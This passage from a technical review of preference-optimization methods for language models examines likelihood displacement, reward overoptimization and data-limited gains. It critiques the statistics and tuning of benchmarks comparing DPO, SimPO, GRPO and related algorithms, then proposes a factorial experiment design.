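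These remedies suggest that the loss matters, but that the usual labels miss the relevant difference. Whether a loss restrains the chosen response separately from the margin predicts displacement better than whether it is logistic or squared, which predicts little. Razin and colleagues didn't test KTO or ORPO, which would be informative test cases.

Some displacement is also expected when the reference model has already trained on the chosen responses. These responses then resemble its own samples, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus a KL divergence, which starts at zero and can only fall as the policy changes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, then fell past a certain point. Displacement is a greater concern in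 mathematics, where few responses are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Research on overoptimization began with separate reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy on its labels. As they optimized against the proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, their formula is

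$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4. Raheja and Pochhi print a quadratic in $d$ both for reinforcement learning and for selecting the best of several samples, although Gao and colleagues found that the two follow different formulas.

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so it might avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones.

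Win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. With small $\beta$, the models did best after training on about a quarter of the data, then got worse before finishing a single pass. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

At a given $\beta$, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC did. It also overoptimized less, with little or no overoptimization at 6.9 billion parameters. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. As in Tang and colleagues' comparison, the tail of the loss doesn't explain SLiC's results. IPO's advantage may come partly from staying at lower KL divergences, since tuning $\beta$ removed most of the differences between losses in that comparison.

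Model size mattered too. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately, whichever loss it was trained with. No survey's classification includes model size.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that penalizing length didn't fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. Length explained more of the variation in DPO's implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more at small KL divergences than at large ones. This is some evidence against the survey's claim that length hacking needs weak regularization, although a stronger correlation with length doesn't mean that the answers are longer.

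Their explanation for overoptimization, which is close to the coverage argument, is that many policies minimize the loss equally well, including some that favour responses nobody has judged. This can't be the whole explanation, because performance in Tang and colleagues' online runs also rose and then fell.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move given the number of comparisons behind it. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

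$$\text{gain}\le\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p=1\%$ and 3,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 4.1, so the gain is at most 2.9 standard deviations, and a KL divergence above 4.1 can't raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit rises only to 4.2 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 8.7. A hundred times as much data therefore justifies about twice the divergence.

The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%. The difference between the two logarithmic forms was not significant for that proxy.

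The upper bound applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, so in principle it includes DPO. But it assumes that a comparison provides no information about responses outside it, whereas language models generalize. The experiments also trained no policy and only used explicit reward models to select or reweight finished responses. If the result carries over to direct alignment methods, a team could predict when overoptimization begins from dataset size and KL divergence. Raheja and Pochhi's third axis covers the source of the data but not the amount.

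### The failures and their supposed predictors

| Failure | Axis said to predict it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Regularization: KL penalty too strong | None found | A stronger penalty moves the optimum towards the reference model |
| Mode collapse | Regularization: KL penalty too weak or absent | The optimal policy concentrates on one response as $\beta$ shrinks | With unanimous labels, DPO's optimum collapses at any $\beta$ |
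| Likelihood displacement | Data source: offline | Larger drops in Tang and colleagues' offline runs; Yan and colleagues found on-policy pairs less affected | Razin and colleagues found severe displacement on the models' own responses and none on other models' |
| Likelihood displacement | Loss: DPO's gradient | Losses that anchor the chosen response reduce it | IPO shows it too, and DPO's result reverses with different pairs |
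| Overoptimization | Reward model: errors in the proxy | Gao and colleagues measured it with proxies | Rafailov and colleagues found it in three methods without a separate reward model |
| Overoptimization | Loss: DPO, IPO or SLiC | IPO was less prone at a given $\beta$ | Tang and colleagues found similar peaks after tuning $\beta$ |
| Length hacking | Biased reward model with weak regularization | Human judges and reward models favour long answers | DPO's implicit reward tracked length more closely at small KL divergences |
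| Distribution shift | Data source: offline | Online runs did better with the same labels | The gap may be small in short runs on the starting model's own responses |

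## Comparing methods fairly to see which axis matters

Much of the conflicting evidence about these axes comes from comparisons that changed several things at once or tuned one method better than another. Large benchmarks run many methods in one codebase, which removes some of these differences but not all.

### Conditions for a fair test

Changing one axis at a time also requires keeping the amount of data fixed. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) does this when testing ways to filter the feedback used to train a model with KTO. The full filter keeps 1,871 examples, and the filter without one of its steps keeps about 4,297. Comparing models trained on these two sets would mix the effect of the step with the effect of having more data, so the paper also trains a model on a random 1,871 of the 4,297, with the same KTO settings. But the paper also compares its method with SPPO trained on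 60,000 prompts, which changes the loss, the data and the judge together.

The methods also need equal tuning rather than identical settings. In Tang and colleagues' first GPO experiment, the best $\beta$ differed about tenfold between losses, so any shared value would have favoured some of them. It is fairer to give every method the same number of trials, over a range that suits it, and to choose the best settings using data other than the final test set.

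Training results vary by chance because data order and other random choices differ between runs. A random seed fixes these choices, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much they affect the results. If two methods are equally good on average and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, one run of each will differ by more than 2 points about half the time. A ranking at one model size also may not hold at another.

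Testing many methods makes false discoveries likely. Suppose a study compares 19 variants with DPO and counts a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If none of the variants differs from DPO and the tests are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one will appear significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect, so the study needs more runs.

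### Eight algorithms at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tried to meet these conditions with about 240 training runs. All started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and used the same software, optimizer and learning rate. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, while supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions.

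The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. SGRPO is a version of GRPO that computes probability ratios token by token, here with four responses per prompt and no KL penalty.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not run | 81.4 |
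| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

The other two algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, are also variants of GRPO. CISPO scored 0.15% at 0.5B and 5.2% at 1.5B, and its KL divergence was undefined, so its runs evidently broke down.

SimPO ranks last among these methods at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and attributes it to scale. The 7B runs also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar results, so LoRA probably didn't cause the inversion. But Li lacked the hardware to test full training at 7B, so LoRA might still have an effect that appears only at that size.

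The scoring rule matters more. The results above use a strict rule, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Li also reports scores under a flexible rule, which counts an answer anywhere in the response.

| Method at 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

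Under the flexible rule, SimPO is the worst of the four preference methods at 7B, just as it is at 1.5B. Its rise to first place therefore reflects formatting. Li acknowledges that formatting drives the inversion, but still recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above. Supervised fine-tuning, however, falls from first at 1.5B to last at 7B under both rules.

Under the flexible rule, which accounts for formatting, the untrained 3B model scores 62.9%, while the trained ones score 44.3% (supervised fine-tuning), 42.9% (DPO) and 40.6% (SimPO). Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score by about 20 points.

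Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The gap between the best and worst shrank from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 points, and the order changed. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new order may be due to chance. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. However, all these models trained on GSM8K, and Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model. The small gap could mean nothing the models learned carried over to MATH. The result doesn't show how the methods would compare if the models trained on MATH.

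### Twenty variants of DPO

In the second part of the study, Li trained 20 variants of DPO, including DPO itself, on 1.5B-parameter models, with five runs each. The table shows a selection.

| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | p-value against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | 0.061 |
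| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | |
| APO | 48.1 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | Below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at the corrected threshold of 0.0026, and it performs worse. Li concludes that loss functions are "the wrong axis" and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

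The experiment is too small to support that. Li states that five runs per variant give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point. But DPO's runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with that much variation the difference would need to be 7 or 8 points for an 80% chance of detection at the corrected threshold. A variant that was truly 4 points better than DPO would pass that threshold only about one time in five. ORPO's measured advantage is 4.1 points, with an uncorrected 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7, so the data are compatible with either no useful improvement or a large one.

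The meaning of the variation between runs is also unclear. After the experiments, Li found that the software had never passed the chosen seed to the data shuffler, so every supervised or preference run saw the data in the same order. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and DPO's average dropped to 49.1%. Li did not retrain the 7B models, so each of their scores effectively comes from a single run. At 7B, SimPO leads DPO by 26 problems out of 1,319.

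Every variant's accuracy differed between the five runs, yet Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants had a final training loss that was identical to the last byte in all five. Identical training should produce identical models, and those models should get identical scores because the tests always took the most likely next token. The averages are close to those from after the bug fix (SimPO scored 38.2% here, 38.7% after the fix and 43.4% before it), which suggests that the seeds had some effect. The paper doesn't explain the contradiction, and the p-values are hard to trust without an explanation.

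Some of the labels are doubtful too. Li's list of variants describes ODPO as online DPO, but it is probably offset DPO, which adds an offset to the margin and is what the abbreviation usually means. The documentation of Li's own software, oxRL's *An Claude-friendly framework for any post-training*, lists ODPO as "Offset DPO" and has a separate entry for online DPO. ODPO's score of 48.4%, which would be surprisingly poor for training on fresh responses, therefore probably isn't evidence about online training.

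Li sorted the variants into families, such as reference-free methods and methods that reweight pairs, and found that no family did consistently better. Grouping them by whether they have a term that acts on the chosen response separately from the margin looks more promising. Five of the top six variants have such a term, and this property was also the best predictor of likelihood displacement. ORPO and CPO train the model to imitate the chosen response, DPOP penalizes any fall in its probability, and SPPO and Cal-DPO set a target for its score. However, this pattern was noticed after the fact, and KTO and APO count against it, since they also score responses separately and did no better than average. The pattern would be worth testing on new data.

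### What a shared beta did to SimPO

Li says the variants used their published default settings because tuning all 20 would have been too expensive. But the list of settings gives $\beta=0.1$ for SimPO, the same as for DPO, with $\gamma=0.5$. The same $\beta$ has a very different effect in the two methods because only SimPO averages over tokens.

With Li's settings, the value inside SimPO's logistic loss reaches zero only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 5. The chosen response's tokens are then typically $e^5$, or about 150, times as probable as the rejected one's. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the illustrative values used earlier for SimPO, a factor of 1.6 is enough.

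| Chosen tokens compared with rejected ones | Weight at $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ | Weight at $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2.7 times as probable | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 7.4 times as probable | 0.57 | 0.05 |

At Li's settings, a pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin keeps almost its full weight. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue in *AMaPO* that SimPO has this problem in general, because a fixed $\gamma$ can keep pushing on pairs already in the right order, which wastes effort and leads to overfitting. A small $\beta$ makes the problem much worse.

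SimPO's poor results at the smaller sizes may therefore be due to these settings rather than the method itself. The same settings gave the best strict score at 7B, so they aren't always harmful, but we would need an experiment that varied $\beta$ to conclude anything about SimPO.

### Do the effects come in the order Li gives?

Li ranks four design choices by how much they change accuracy: model scale (about 50 points), training paradigm (about 10), online or offline training (about 9) and the loss function (about 1). Li doesn't show how these figures were calculated, but comparisons in the paper's results give figures close to each of them.

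| Choice | Li's figure | Closest comparison | Other comparisons with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 50 | Untrained models, 0.5B to 7B: +56 | Untrained models, 1.5B to 3B: −20 |
| Training paradigm | 10 | SimPO over supervised fine-tuning at 7B: +9.4 | DPO over supervised fine-tuning at 1.5B: −5.3 |
| Online or offline | 9 | SGRPO over DPO at 1.5B: +8.9 | SGRPO over supervised fine-tuning at 1.5B: +3.6; over DPO at 0.5B: −1.5 |
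| Loss function | 1 | DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B before the bug fix: 1.2 apart | The same three after the fix: 3.2 apart; DPO and SimPO: 10.4 apart |

The scale figure compares models before any further training, so it measures how good the starting models are. It also partly reflects a difference in testing, because the prompts for the 0.5B model included no worked examples, while those for the 1.5B and 7B models included eight. Larger models are usually better at mathematics, but this doesn't help anyone choose a training method for a model whose size is already settled.

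The comparison between paradigms varies the training data as well as the method. Supervised fine-tuning used GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference methods used the models' own attempts.

The figure for online training is the most important one for classification, and it rests on one comparison that changes nearly everything. SGRPO differs from DPO in at least these ways:

- It trains on fresh responses, not stored ones.
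- It uses a numerical reward for each response, not a label for a pair.
- It compares four responses to a prompt, not two.
- It has no reference model restraining it.
- It used about 2.8 GPU-hours per run, against 0.33 for DPO.

Any of these could explain the 8.9-point gap, so the gap isn't evidence against Wu, Ma and colleagues' claim that GRPO and DPO are equivalent, although Li presents it as partly contradicting them. Their argument is about the two losses, and these runs also differed in their data.

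One comparison in the study holds sampling fixed. GSPO differs from SGRPO mainly in computing the probability ratio for a whole response instead of each token. SGRPO scored 12.6 points higher at 0.5B and about 18 points higher at 1.5B. The second figure is less certain because the GSPO model had finished only one of three passes through the data. Both algorithms are online and belong to the GRPO family, so the gap is a difference between losses. It is larger than the effect Li attributes to online training and far larger than the 1 point Li attributes to the loss.

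The ranking therefore can't serve as a general guide, because its order depends on which methods represent each choice, at which size and on which task. The study gives stronger evidence that small changes to DPO's loss rarely bring large gains when the data stay the same, which fits Tang and colleagues' results on summarization.

### A benchmark with equal tuning

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned the methods more carefully in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They gave each algorithm the same amount of tuning, testing 27 combinations of settings, with three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm. They consulted the methods' inventors about which values to try. The project used more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips.

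The abstract gives the number of algorithms as seventeen, but the introduction lists sixteen and the results cover eighteen. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, which seems to be an earlier version of the work, also gives the number as sixteen.

The policy was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. It was trained to summarize Reddit posts, scored by either a reward model or a rule based on word overlap and length, and to answer questions from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored by a reward model. For the two tasks with a reward model, a larger Gemma model compared each algorithm's best policy with the starting model on 200 prompts. The table gives the win rates in percent for some of the algorithms, in Spangher and colleagues' three groups.

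| Algorithm | Group | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 69 | 69 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 58 | 59 |
| Deep Q-networks | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 35 | 42 |
| DPO | Direct preference | 69 | 69 |
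| IPO | Direct preference | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | Direct preference | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | Direct preference | 48 | 52 |
| Best-of-N cloning | Sampling | 68 | 58 |

REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, older than PPO. Deep Q-networks, known for learning to play Atari games, estimate the value of each possible action. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled responses.

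Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as the consistent leaders. But IPO was hardly consistent, because it did no better than chance on the second task.

Whether a method uses a reward model predicts almost nothing about its win rate here. Direct preference methods averaged a win rate of 60% on summaries, compared with 56% for reinforcement learning methods, but on the other task they averaged 55%, compared with 57%. Win rates varied much more within the reinforcement learning group, from 35% to 75% on summaries, so the specific method was a much better predictor than the group.

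Even this comparison of groups may be confounded by whether each method trained online. Spangher and colleagues mention that their DPO was online, collecting new preferences during training, although they describe its group as bypassing a reward model. They don't say whether the other direct methods were online too. If IPO trained on stored pairs, its 18-point deficit on helpfulness and harmlessness could come from the responses rather than the loss. DPO's success in this benchmark is also no evidence for offline DPO, which is what most people mean by the name.

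The win rates are also imprecise. With 200 prompts, each has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way, so GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be chance. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a policy that truly won every comparison would score 70%, and a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 4. GRPO's 75% is above that 70% maximum, which could be due to sampling error, or the judge could be biased towards certain kinds of summary.

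Equal budgets didn't guarantee that every method reached its best performance. Most of the winning runs used the lowest learning rate in the planned range, so some methods might have improved with a lower one. The tests also used only one model size, so they can't show whether the ranking of methods changes with scale.

### Changing the data instead

Both benchmarks vary the algorithm. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) varied the dataset instead. They trained eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on each of five public collections of preference pairs, keeping each model's DPO settings the same across datasets. They used a version of DPO that divides scores by length, with $\beta=5$ for seven of the models and 0.5 for the eighth. These values are another sign that $\beta=0.1$ is very low for a method that averages over tokens.

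The table shows the average score over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following for two of the models. It also shows scores on two of those tests for Llama alone.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Llama, instruction following | Llama, programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 72.5 | 57.9 |
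| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| ORPO (a dataset, not the method) | 52.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 70.7 |

TuluDPO gave the highest average of the five datasets for all eight models. The gap between the best and worst dataset ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points. The order of ORPO and UltraFeedback is less clear, because the summary for the six other models swaps their results relative to the detailed tables. The effects are also partly predictable. Pairs about code helped most with programming, and they lowered Llama's score on a science reasoning test by ten points.

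The choice of dataset combines several axes. TuluDPO is the largest of the five, and the datasets also differ in topics, who wrote the responses and how reliable the labels are. An independent reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the datasets.

Djuhera and colleagues used such annotations to assemble UltraMix, a selection of 190,000 pairs, 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It raised the average by another 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, and beat TuluDPO on all eight models. They adjusted the selection after seeing where a first version scored badly on the same 14 tests, which probably inflates the result for Llama and Qwen. The other six models are a better check, though they were scored on the same tests. Filtering by prompt quality alone, or by agreement with the reward model alone, didn't beat TuluDPO.

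The experiments used only DPO, so they can't establish the title's suggestion that data matter more than algorithms. The GSM8K results can be roughly compared with Li's. Changing the dataset moved Qwen 7B's score by up to 5.5 points, and in Li's study changing the preference loss moved a Qwen 7B model's score by up to 5.6 points, or 4.0 under the flexible rule. The two studies started from different versions of the model and trained on different material, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, the results give reason not to assume that either choice is negligible.

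The choices of data and loss differ more clearly in how well their results carry over. The best dataset for one model was the best for all eight, while the best method in Li's results changed with model size and scoring rule. The effect of the choice of data is therefore easier to predict beforehand than the effect of the choice of loss, even where the two effects are about the same size.

### A factorial experiment

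A factorial experiment tests every combination of several choices, so each choice can be judged with the others held fixed. Li's comparison of LoRA with full training at two sizes was an attempt at one, with a cell missing. Four choices with two options each would separate most of what the comparison between SGRPO and DPO mixes together:

| Factor | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Sampled once from the starting model | Sampled from the current policy |
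| Judge | A program that checks answers | A reward model trained on the program's verdicts |
| Loss | DPO | GRPO with groups of two |
| Model size | 1.5B | 7B |

Groups of two are important for isolating the effect of the loss, because GRPO's coefficients are then +1 and −1 even when the rewards come from a reward model. The model therefore trains on the same pairs under both losses, and each loss uses only which response in a pair ranks higher. Group size could be tested afterwards with GRPO alone.

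Running GRPO on stored responses is unusual but possible, as long as the team saves the token probabilities when it samples the responses. Every run should use the same number of updates and the same number of pairs per update. The program will score many pairs as ties (both right or both wrong) and the reward model almost none, so the prompts left in the data would still differ somewhat between the two.

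There are 16 combinations. Tuning each one with three learning rates and three strengths of the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model takes 9 × 16 = 144 runs, scored on problems reserved for tuning. Training each combination with its best settings and five new seeds takes another 80. The total is 224 runs, slightly fewer than Li used.

The design is efficient because every final run helps measure every factor. The average effect of the loss, for example, comes from comparing 40 runs with 40 others. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either way. Comparing five runs with five, as Li did for each variant, gives an interval about three times as wide.

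The interactions may be more informative than the average effects. For example, the team would test whether the loss matters more with stored responses than with fresh ones by comparing its effect in the two settings, with an interval of about 1.8 points either way. Four average effects and six such interactions make ten tests, so the corrected significance threshold is 0.005.

Based on Li's reported compute, the 112 runs at 1.5B would take about 175 GPU-hours. The 7B runs would take far more, about 3,200 GPU-hours if fresh sampling increases compute by the same factor as at 1.5B. The whole experiment would then cost around $10,000 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour. A team with less money could keep the program as the only judge and stay at 1.5B, which leaves four combinations and 56 runs. It could also vary the preference dataset instead of model size, using two datasets of equal size, to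 measure the effects of data and loss in the same experiment.

The team should write down beforehand which option it expects to win in each combination. If GRPO's loss beats DPO's on fresh responses but does worse on stored ones, the average effect of the loss could be close to zero even though the loss matters in every run. The team should also score the trained models with both a strict and a flexible rule.
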